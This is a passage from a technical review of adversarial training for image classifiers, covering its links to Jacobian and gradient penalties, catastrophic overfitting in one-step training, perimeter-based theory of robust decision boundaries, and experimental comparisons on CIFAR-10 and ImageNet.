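*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* has the strongest title in this literature. In it, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) study the network's outputs instead of its loss. Let f(x) be the vector of logits, the scores for each class before the network turns them into probabilities. The network's units are ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. At any given x, each unit is either on or off, and this pattern of activations divides the input space into regions, called cells. Inside a cell the network is exactly linear, apart from a constant. Its derivative is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per logit and one column per input:

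J(x) = W_L Φ_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ Φ_1 W_1

Here W_1 to W_L are the weight matrices of the L layers, and each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive unit.

The (p, q) operator norm of the Jacobian is the largest change in the logits, measured in the ℓq norm, per unit of movement of the input, measured in the ℓp norm:

‖J‖_(p,q) = max over ‖v‖_p = 1 of ‖Jv‖_q

For a single logit with weights (3, −4), this is the dual norm of the weights, which equals 4, 5 or 7 for p = 1, 2 or ∞, respectively. For several logits with p = q = 2, it is the spectral norm (largest singular value) of J.

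The power method is a standard way to compute the spectral norm. It multiplies a starting vector v by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Suppose J stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. J stretches the starting vector v = (0.6, 0.8) by a factor of 1.97. One round turns v into about (0.99, 0.15), which J stretches by a factor of 2.97. After a second round, the factor is within 0.001 of the spectral norm, which is 3.

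Projected gradient ascent on the input, the same procedure as PGD, goes through a similar cycle. A forward pass through the network shows how the perturbation changes the logits, a backward pass multiplies a direction in logit space by the transpose of J, and the projection rescales the result. Theorem 1 of Roth and colleagues proves that the two procedures are identical under four conditions:

- The whole ball of radius ε around the sample lies inside one cell, so the Jacobian is constant there.
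- The adversary maximizes ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q, the distance between the original and perturbed logits.
- The step size tends to infinity, so each step discards the previous perturbation and keeps only the direction of the current gradient.
- Both p and q are 1, 2 or ∞.

Training then minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times the adversary's maximum, which equals the ordinary loss plus λε‖J‖_(p,q).

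When the first two conditions hold, f(x + δ) − f(x) is exactly Jδ, so the two objectives are equal by the definition of the operator norm. The theorem also shows that the two algorithms take the same steps. This is useful when the norm is NP-hard to compute, as it is for three of the nine combinations of p and q, including p = ∞ with q = 2. In those cases, neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the maximum, but both produce the same approximations to it.

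The choice of loss is the most restrictive condition. The distance between logits ignores the label, so a perturbation that makes the network more confident in the right answer counts as much as a harmful one. This distance also never flattens out, so the adversary can always achieve the full effect, as in regression with the absolute error, and the penalty separates from the rest of the loss. Ordinary adversarial training instead uses the cross-entropy at the perturbed input, and its penalty shrinks on samples that the network classifies confidently.

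Roth and colleagues use the theorem to explain why gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training give too little protection against iterative attacks. Both correspond to a single round of the power method, whose result may be far from the top singular vector. This explanation fits their own loss better than the cross-entropy, for which the input gradient already gives the best direction to first order and further steps help only if the gradient changes inside the ball.

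### Singular values and local linearity

Roth and colleagues also ran experiments under conditions that the theorem does not cover, using the cross-entropy, ten attack steps of size 0.2ε, and radii large enough for units to switch on or off. On CIFAR-10, they compared adversarial training with a penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each sample, and with Yoshida and Miyato's earlier penalty on the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix. They tuned the penalties to make clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) roughly equal across the methods. The table shows the results for a seven-layer network with a Euclidean radius of 1.75.

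| Training method | Clean accuracy | Singular values of the Jacobian | Robustness to attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.5% | large | low |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | much smaller | high |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm | 84.6% | much smaller | about the same as adversarial |
| Penalty on each layer's spectral norm | 81.5% | almost unchanged | little better than ordinary |

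The singular values were computed at 200 random test images and at perturbed versions of them. For every trained network, the adversarial perturbations lined up most closely with the top singular vectors. On a larger network, a Wide ResNet, adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty again had similar clean accuracy (91.8% and 91.3%) and were about equally robust.

Roth and colleagues measured local linearity by moving each input increasingly far and comparing the last hidden layer with its linear prediction. The adversarially trained network and the one with the Jacobian penalty stayed close to linear up to the training radius of 1.75, even in adversarial directions, while the ordinary network did not. Both methods also enlarged the cells around test images but did not affect cells around random points far from the data.

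These results support an approximate correspondence at a realistic radius, but they do not extend the proof. Roth and colleagues say that extending it to allow for units that switch would be highly nontrivial, because the effect of each switch depends on the exact weights. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) states the same limit for its own method, whose linear expansion describes one cell close to the input, whereas projected gradient ascent can follow the loss into other cells.

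### Three meanings of "Lipschitz regularization"

A network's Lipschitz constant equals its largest gradient norm over all inputs. Papers use the phrase "Lipschitz regularization" for penalties on three different quantities:

- the gradient norm at the training samples
- the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest gradient norm within a distance ε of a sample
- an upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant, usually the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices

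A one-dimensional example shows how much they can differ. The score is −1 for inputs below −0.05, rises with a slope of 20 between −0.05 and 0.05, and is +1 for inputs above 0.05. A network with two ReLUs can compute this as 20 max(0, x + 0.05) − 20 max(0, x − 0.05) − 1. Its layers have norms of √2 and 20√2, so their product is 40. The table compares the largest fall in the score of a sample at x = 1 with the fall predicted by multiplying each quantity by ε.

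| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True largest fall | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at the sample | 0 | 0 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 0 | 20 |
| Global Lipschitz constant | 10 | 20 |
| Product of layer norms | 20 | 40 |

The gradient at the sample may give too low an estimate, while the other three give upper bounds. The first-order argument concerns only the gradient at the sample. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) penalizes the average gradient norm and the Lipschitz constant in separate terms, and traces only the average gradient term to one-step adversarial training. The exact identity for distributional robustness described earlier involves the global Lipschitz constant and holds only for convex losses.

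The Jacobian spectral norm that Roth and colleagues penalize is the local Lipschitz constant of the logits if the ball lies inside one cell. If the ball crosses into other cells, the Jacobian at its center no longer bounds that constant.

The product of layer norms can be a loose bound on a network's Lipschitz constant for two reasons. First, a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, but each has a norm of 2, so the product for the pair is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is 4^10, or about a million, although the true constant is 1. Second, the product counts the weights of inactive units, which have no effect at a given input.

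The other reason is that even the exact global Lipschitz constant depends on regions with no data. Roth and colleagues point out that an ideal robust classifier would be constant within each class and change sharply between classes. Those sharp changes in the gaps between classes would make its Lipschitz constant very large, so a global penalty would discourage a good classifier. However, a global bound also holds at test inputs, which a penalty at the training samples cannot guarantee.

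Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalizing the norms of the layers in the paper that first described adversarial examples. Shaham and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they knew of no experiments with the idea. In the later comparison by Roth and colleagues, the penalty added almost no robustness.

### Curvature at realistic radii

*L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) relays a common objection to gradient penalties, which is that they restrict the network only very near the training examples. How near is near enough depends on the curvature. To second order, the change in loss is

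g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The first term grows in proportion to ε and the second in proportion to ε².

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ radius, moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. At the 0.5% radius that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used, the distance is about 0.28. For the same network, the curvature term is therefore about six times as large relative to the gradient term at 8/255 as it is at 0.5%.

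Suppose that moving a fraction t of the way along a one-step attack raises the loss by 4t(1 − t). The slope at the start is 4, so the linear approximation predicts an increase of 4 for the full step. The actual increase is 0, because the loss peaks halfway and then falls back to its starting value. Training on the full step would therefore not penalize the increase of 1 that an attacker could cause by stopping halfway.

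### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained with one-step attacks can develop this shape. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly drops to almost zero, while the network stays accurate under the one-step attack it trains on. They wanted to show that one-step training could replace PGD with much less computation, and found that the outcome depended on where the attack starts and how far it moves. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255.

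| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The one-step runs took about 12 minutes each and the PGD run about 69.

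Wong and colleagues suspected that without a random start, or with very long steps, the network overfits to a narrow set of perturbations on the boundary of the allowed ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation into a corner of the ball, where each pixel changes by exactly ±ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, versus 50.5% with ordinary PGD training, so the lack of variety in the perturbations was not the problem.

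One proposed explanation for why a random start helps is that it shortens the perturbation, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. The attack clips the sum of the random start and the gradient step to the allowed ball, so a step of 10/255 from a random start ends up about as long, on average, as a plain step of 7/255. Training with the plain one-step attack at 7/255 and stopping early gave 45.4% accuracy under attack, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. With the full step of 8/255, accuracy was 36.4%.

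To follow the collapse, they measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradients at a sample and at a random point in the ball around it. It is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. In their CIFAR-10 run, the collapse happened around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

| | Before the collapse | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
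| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under the one-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under the one-step attack, so the linear approximation was very good, but it then failed within a single epoch. The one-step training loss equals the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty only while the gradient stays roughly constant across the ball, and one-step training does nothing to keep it constant. A network can lower the training loss by reducing its slope, as in the regularization account, or by becoming curved enough within the ball that the one-step attack overshoots.

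The failure can also occur in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, so tiny random changes to the image switched many ReLUs on. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In Roth and colleagues' terms, the filter had divided the ball into many cells with very different Jacobians.

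GradAlign, a remedy for this collapse, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment. The penalty depends on the gradient's direction, not its size, so it targets the curvature that the first-order argument leaves out. It prevented the collapse even at a radius of 32/255, but made one-step training take about three times as long. Random starts are less reliable. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), they only postponed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Two-step PGD can also collapse, but at larger radii. Whether training collapses also depends on the data, since plain one-step training on ImageNet did not collapse at radii of 2/255 and 4/255.

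### Recent work on the collapse

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed network trained at 8/255 against one-step attacks of many sizes. Its accuracy was high against steps of 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255, much like the hump in the example above. They call this epsilon overfitting and blame training that always uses the same large step.

They also linked the loss of alignment to the Hessian. For a small step of size α in direction v, the gradient changes from g to about g + αHv, and only the part of Hv at right angles to g turns it. The alignment between the two gradients therefore falls short of 1 by about

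(α²/2) · ‖part of Hv perpendicular to g‖² / ‖g‖²

Training computes both gradients anyway, so monitoring their alignment adds almost no computation. In one run, the alignment began to fall about 50 batches (the groups of samples used for each weight update) before accuracy under one-step and multi-step attacks visibly diverged. The SORA method uses a similar measure to set the size of the attack, taking longer steps when the loss is nearly linear and shorter ones when it curves. It prevented the collapse on all the data sets tested, using the same settings for each.

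The formula is only a rough guide for ReLU networks. The network is affine inside each cell, so the Hessian of the loss there reflects only the curvature of the cross-entropy. Most of the bending in the loss comes from changes in the network's slope between cells, which second derivatives at a single point don't measure.

Other explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. This change accompanies the collapse and is compatible with the geometric account. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) prevents the collapse at 8/255 by adapting the norm that limits the one-step attack, without adding noise. This result fits the view that the shape and length of the perturbation matter more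 than randomness.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during one-step training. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout, at 44% to 46%.

Pan then evaluated the network along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the one-step attack at each point. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this line, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. The loss was no lower at the collapsed end, so the collapsed weights were not a better solution to the training problem, but the loss gave almost no push toward the robust weights.

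Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain one-step training because, according to Pan, the weights keep drifting and the average eventually drifts with them. It does work when combined with penalties on the difference between the original and perturbed logits. With these penalties, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none collapsed with it. One of the penalties is the square of the distance that the adversary maximizes in the q = 2 case of the theorem of Roth and colleagues.

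## What does adversarial training penalize when the classifier can be any function?

For deep networks, adversarial training only approximately matches a gradient penalty, and the approximation can fail. If the classifier can be any function and the loss counts errors, adversarial training is exactly equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty. This penalty depends only on how much data lies near the decision boundary and contains no weights or gradients.

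Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved this identity. They treat a classifier as a region A of the input space, with the label +1 inside A and −1 outside. Under the 0–1 loss and a per-sample radius ε, an adversary can produce an error on a sample in two cases. Either the classifier already gets the sample wrong, or it gets the sample right but gives the opposite label to some input less than ε away. The two cases never overlap, so

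adversarial error = ordinary error + share of the data that is correctly classified but less than ε from the boundary

The identity holds for every region A, every norm and every data distribution, including a finite training set. Zhang, Xing and colleagues had already split the error in the same way in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), and built a training method, TRADES, on a differentiable upper bound. Bungert and colleagues later showed that the identity's second term behaves like the length of A's boundary.

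### Exposed data as a perimeter

The perimeter of a region in the plane is the length of its boundary. One way to measure it is to paint a strip of width ε along the boundary and divide the strip's area by ε. Similarly, Bungert and colleagues divide the share of exposed data (correctly classified samples within ε of the boundary) by ε. They call the result a nonlocal perimeter because it depends on everything within ε of the boundary. Adversarial training minimizes the ordinary error plus ε times this perimeter.

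Unlike ordinary length, this perimeter depends on where the data are. A long stretch of boundary adds nothing to the perimeter if no data lie near it. Samples the classifier already gets wrong don't count either, since the adversary gains nothing by moving them.

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05. The true label is −1 everywhere except on an "island" in the middle, where it is +1. A classifier that predicts +1 on the island has two boundary points. An adversary can push any input within 0.05 of a boundary point across it, so each boundary point leaves 0.10 of the data vulnerable.

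| | Island 0.15 wide | Island 0.30 wide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial error if the classifier keeps the island | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial error if it labels everything −1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Adversarial training therefore erases the narrow island and keeps the wide one. The cutoff is a width of 4ε, so with ε = 0.03 it would also keep the narrow island, with a penalty of 0.12. Erasing small islands is useful if they come from mislabeled samples, but if the island is real, the classifier loses 15% of its ordinary accuracy.

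There can be more than one solution. For the narrow island, a +1 region up to 0.05 wide in the center gives the same adversarial error as no region at all, because the only samples it exposes to attack would be errors anyway. For the wide island, either boundary point can move by up to 0.05 in either direction without changing the total. Bungert and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, there is a smallest and a largest solution. With Euclidean attacks, at least one solution has a boundary without corners, even if the best classifier without an adversary has a jagged one.

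### Soft classifiers and total variation

A soft classifier outputs a number u(x) between 0 and 1 instead of a label. Its loss on a sample x with label y, coded as 0 or 1, is |u(x) − y|. The penalty is a form of total variation, which for a function on a line is the total amount it rises and falls. A function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 has a total variation of 2, however steep the changes are.

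The nonlocal version takes the largest rise in u within ε of each sample labeled 0 and the largest fall within ε of each sample labeled 1, averages these changes over the data, and divides by ε. The result equals the perimeter of the region where u(x) ≥ t, averaged over all thresholds t between 0 and 1.

The adversarial loss of a soft classifier is therefore the average adversarial error of its thresholded versions, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those errors. For example, if u is 0.5 on the narrow island and 0 elsewhere, the ordinary loss is 0.075 and the penalty is 0.10. Their sum, 0.175, is halfway between the totals for keeping the island and erasing it.

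The soft problem is convex in u, and thresholding any of its solutions gives a solution to the original problem. This does not make training a neural network convex, because u is not a convex function of the network's weights.

### Comparison with a weight norm

For a linear classifier, this penalty differs from a norm of the weights. With w = (3, −4), a correctly classified sample with a margin of 0.4 lies 0.08 from the boundary, so a Euclidean adversary with ε = 0.1 can move it across the boundary. Doubling w and the bias b doubles the margin and any norm of the weights, but the sample is still 0.08 from the boundary and the perimeter does not change.

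Moving the training data away from the boundary lowers the perimeter but does not change the norm of a given w. Two networks that label every input the same way have the same perimeter, even if their weights are entirely different. A score can also be arbitrarily steep between the classes without being penalized, provided no data lie there.

The norm appeared in the earlier identities because the hinge loss and the squared error measure the size of an error. The 0–1 loss only records whether the sample crosses the boundary.

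### What happens as ε shrinks

*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) proves that, for Euclidean attacks, the nonlocal perimeter converges to the length of the boundary weighted by the density of the data when the density of each class varies continuously. In the limit, a piece of boundary counts twice as much where the data are twice as dense.

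In one dimension with continuous densities, each boundary point adds about ε times the density to the penalty. Both labels are equally common at the best boundary, so about half of the nearby samples are already misclassified and only the other half add to the penalty. The island's boundary points add twice as much because the labels change abruptly there, so all the nearby data are correctly classified.

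Bungert and Stinson show that, under a further regularity condition, solutions of adversarial training approach a Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible ordinary error. If several classifiers share that error, for instance because both labels are equally likely in some region, the limit is one with the smallest weighted perimeter.

Jumps in the densities complicate this rule. Bungert and Stinson give an example on the interval from −2 to 2 in which every threshold from −1 to 1 has an ordinary error of 25%, and the threshold at −1 has the smallest limiting perimeter. But for ε = 0.1, a direct calculation gives an adversarial error of 28.1% at −1 and 27.5% at every threshold from −0.9 to 0.9. The limiting perimeter is small at −1 only because it allows the boundary to shift slightly, and that shift increases ordinary error by more than it reduces exposed data.

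For a fixed ε, the shape of the boundary also matters. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the +1 region is a disc whose best radius is 1. Enlarging the disc slightly exposes −1 samples along a circle of radius 1.1 to attack and protects +1 samples along a circle of radius 0.9. These effects balance at the best radius, so the +1 samples on the inner circle must be 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22 times as dense as the −1 samples on the outer one. Along a straight boundary, the two densities would be equal. Adversarial training therefore tends to shrink regions that bulge outward.

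In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) use a general form of this balance to explain how far the boundary can move. They assume that the Bayes classifier is unique and that the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from its boundary. The adversarial boundary then stays within a constant times ε of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners.

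*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) had already shown that the solutions converge to the Bayes classifier, but with a much slower guaranteed rate of ε^(1/(d+2)) for d features. With ten features and ε = 0.01, the three rates are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.68, ignoring constants.

In *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) modified adversarial training into a sequence of small steps, each of which reduces the nonlocal perimeter. As ε goes to zero, the boundary moves by a weighted mean curvature flow, in which sharply bent sections move fastest and straighten out. Without the weights, a circle of radius r would shrink at speed 1/r. They suggest that adversarial training may work because it shortens the boundary locally, although their proof covers the modified scheme, not the usual algorithm.

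### The 2026 duality result

The nonlocal total variation contains a maximum over a ball around each sample, so it has kinks where it has no ordinary derivative. Standard training finds one bad perturbation and differentiates the loss there. Bungert and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* that the classical theorem behind this step requires the worst perturbation to be unique, and often it is not.

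Their paper, first posted in April 2026, replaces the single worst point with a probability distribution over the ball. The largest value of u in the ball equals the largest average of u that any such distribution can give, since a distribution can put all its mass on a maximizer. Choosing a distribution for every sample defines a random walk whose steps are at most ε long. The total variation is then the maximum of an expression linear in u, taken over pairs of random walks, one for each label.

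This form gives all the subgradients, which replace the derivative at a kink. Suppose a sample labeled 0 lies at x, and the largest nearby value of u is at y. The sample's contribution to the subgradient is positive at y and negative at x, because raising u at y increases the penalty and raising it at x reduces it. If two points tie for the largest value, the walk can split its mass between them in any proportion, and each split gives a subgradient.

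Bungert and Schmitt prove that every subgradient has this form for continuous functions on a compact space. For bounded functions that may not be continuous, they describe the subgradients only through limits. Similar dual formulas led to efficient algorithms for removing noise from images, but Bungert and Schmitt leave an algorithm for adversarial training to future work.

### Do trained networks reach these solutions?

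The identity holds on a finite training set, but it then constrains the boundary only near the samples. If samples with opposite labels are always at least 2ε apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training sample has zero adversarial training error, even if many of the labels are wrong. Its boundary can still wind freely between the samples.

Morris and colleagues extend their distance bounds to finite data, but these bounds require enough samples to fill the space densely. With ten features and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means about 10^15 samples when the Bayes boundary has corners. When the boundary is smooth, the sharper bound requires slightly more than 10^20. The bounds also apply to exact solutions over all possible regions, not to the output of a trained network.

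*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to practice, with networks that have one hidden layer of ReLUs and minimize the training loss plus the nonlocal total variation and weight decay. The number of samples n and the number of hidden units grow, while ε and the weight decay coefficient shrink at the same rate. For example, with n hidden units, ε and the coefficient can both equal n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million samples.

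In this limit, a subsequence of the solutions converges to a function with the lowest possible expected loss. Among such functions, it minimizes the total variation plus a multiple of the Barron seminorm, which is the smallest weight decay penalty needed to represent the function with a network of unlimited width. The penalty therefore depends on the weights again, but through a separate term that comes from weight decay rather than the adversary.

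The theorem applies to weights that minimize the objective or bring it very close to its minimum. It does not show that gradient descent finds such weights. The objective matches adversarial training exactly for the loss |u(x) − y| but not for cross-entropy, and the proof does not cover deep networks.

Lunk and colleagues tested the prediction on two-dimensional data in a square. In the central part, the two labels are random and equally likely, so the best boundary there is not unique. They trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on 1,000 points, using cross-entropy. Ordinary training produced a boundary that oscillated to fit the random labels. Adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks and training with the total variation penalty both produced a much shorter boundary, with sections parallel to the axes.

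The dual norm explains the boundary's direction. The strip of points that an ℓ∞ adversary can push across the boundary is √2 times as wide when the boundary is diagonal as when it is parallel to an axis. With Euclidean attacks, which have no preferred direction, the boundary in the central square was roughly diagonal.

Deeper networks showed a related effect on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Stronger ℓ∞ adversarial training made the input gradients smaller in ℓ1 norm and concentrated them on fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, neither weight decay nor Euclidean attacks concentrated the gradients, which suggests that the concentration comes from the norm of the attack.

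## Does adversarial training behave like a regularizer in experiments?

Researchers can test the regularization account by replacing the attack with an explicit penalty and checking whether the network is equally robust. Explicit penalties have recovered most of the robustness of adversarial training. Researchers can also keep the attack and check whether it narrows the gap between training and test performance or raises accuracy on unperturbed data, as regularizers usually do. Adversarial training often lowers that accuracy instead, and it can widen the gap.

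### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under attack, depends on how good the attack is. This is a particular problem for gradient penalties. Most attacks follow the input gradient, so a network with tiny or misleading gradients can withstand these attacks and still be easy to fool in some other way, which is called gradient masking.

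To reduce this problem, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein retested 49 published networks, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. One network had 89% accuracy against one of the PGD versions and 0% against the four attacks combined.

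In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman derived a condition that shows why small gradients are not enough. Let s be the lead of the correct class, meaning its score minus the highest score of any other class. Let g be the gradient of this lead with respect to the input, and let ω(ε) be the largest error of the linear approximation for perturbations of size up to ε. The label is safe if

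ε‖g‖_* + ω(ε) < s

Dividing all of a network's scores by 10 divides every term in the condition by 10, so the gradient shrinks but the network is no more robust. A penalty could target the condition's gradient g or its approximation error ω.

### Trials of explicit penalties

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalized the squared Euclidean norm of the input gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and on images of letters (notMNIST). They chose the penalty strength that did best against one-step attacks computed on another network, considering only strengths that kept at least 97% of ordinary accuracy.

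The penalized networks resisted attacks transferred from other networks. They generally did better than adversarially trained networks when the perturbation was larger than 0.3, the radius used in adversarial training. However, the penalized networks seemed vulnerable to attacks computed directly on them. The adversarial training in this comparison used only one-step attacks, so the results do not show how the penalty compares with PGD training. The two defenses also failed on different images, and on SVHN combining them gave the best protection against most attacks, which suggests that they were not interchangeable.

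Later studies used stronger attacks and a range of penalties. Finlay and Oberman penalized the squared ℓ1 norm of the gradient on CIFAR-10. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) penalized the ℓ1 norm itself on ImageNet. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) penalized the change in the gradient over a short step, which measures curvature. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) penalized the largest error of the linear approximation within the allowed perturbation ball, together with a gradient term.

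The table compares each penalty with adversarial training from the same paper. All attacks are ℓ∞, and each pair of numbers is clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in percent.

| Penalty | Data | ε | Attack in the test | With the penalty | With adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared gradient norm | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Best of four attacks | 91.0 / 41.3 | 83.7 / 54.0 |
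| Gradient norm | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 77.8 / 51.6 | 77.2 / 56.1 |
| Curvature | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20-step PGD | 83.1 / 41.4 | 87.3 / 45.8 |
| Local linearity | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn | 86.3 / 52.8 | 85.3 / 49.8 |
| Local linearity | ImageNet | 4/255 | PGD aimed at any wrong class | 72.7 / 47.0 | 69.2 / 39.7 |

### Gradient penalties

The first row is hard to interpret because the penalized network has much higher clean accuracy. Finlay and Oberman also trained a network adversarially at the smaller radius of 2/255, which makes a better comparison. It was more accurate than the penalized network on clean images (93.8% against 91.0%), at 2/255 (83.2% against 81.5%) and at 8/255 (46.1% against 41.3%). They report an advantage of about 5 points for adversarial training, which matches this network's lead at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 was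 almost 13 points ahead at that radius.

Training with the penalty took about 5 hours, compared with 11 or 12. Finlay and Oberman also trained penalized networks on ImageNet, where adversarial training would have taken too long to include for comparison. They counted an image as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes. The stronger of two Euclidean gradient penalties raised accuracy at 2/255 from 10% to 47%, but accuracy at 8/255 was only 4%.

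The ImageNet result of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is a fairer test because the two networks have almost the same clean accuracy. They used a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, and computed the penalty only on unperturbed images. Adversarial training was ahead by 0.4 points at a radius of 1/255, 1.2 points at 2/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255. The first-order argument implies that the gap should widen, because the linear approximation gets worse as the radius grows. However, the adversarially trained network was trained only at 4/255, and it might have done better at the smaller radii if it had been trained at them.

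Increasing the weight on the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 51.6% to 52.5%, which did not close the gap. Clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to about 76.2%.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that earlier gradient penalties had done poorly partly because the networks used ReLUs, activation functions with a kink at zero. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached 16.9% clean accuracy and 6.8% robust accuracy with ReLUs. Changing only the activation function to GELU, which is smooth, raised these to 60.3% and 30.0%. Adversarial training barely depended on this choice, with robust accuracies of 31.6% for ReLUs and 32.6% for GELUs.

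Their explanation is that the gradient of a ReLU network jumps when a unit switches on or off. Gradient descent on the penalty needs the derivative of that gradient, which doesn't capture the jumps. Finlay and Oberman used ReLUs without such a collapse, possibly because they estimated the gradient norm from the change in loss over a short step, which can include some of the jumps.

The two kinds of training still produced different networks. On images that the adversarially trained Swin Transformer misclassified, its gradients were nearly always large, while the penalized network had many small ones. Aligning a network's gradients with the edges in each image can also make it robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another network this way, without penalizing the size of its gradients. It had 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% robust accuracy, compared with 0% robust accuracy for ordinary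 training.

### Curvature and local linearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that adversarial training makes the loss much closer to linear around each image. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack at 4/255 and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, its accuracy under the same attacks was 61.0% and 56.9%. The extra steps helped the attacker much less, as expected if the loss were nearly linear.

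They also showed how curvature reduces robustness. Suppose the loss is approximately quadratic near an image, the gradient has length G, the largest curvature is ν and the loss must rise by c to change the label. The smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes the label then has a length of at least

(G/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1)

With G = c = 1, this distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is near zero, and 0.5 when ν = 4. Higher curvature can therefore halve a network's guaranteed distance even if its gradient at the image stays the same.

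Fine-tuning ordinary networks with the curvature penalty for 20 epochs tested whether lower curvature was a cause of robustness or only a side effect. It recovered most of the robustness of adversarial training. The result held against 100-step PGD and a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking was not the main explanation. In the AutoAttack test, the larger penalized network had 38.5% robust accuracy, compared with 44.0% for a standard adversarially trained network, which also had higher clean accuracy.

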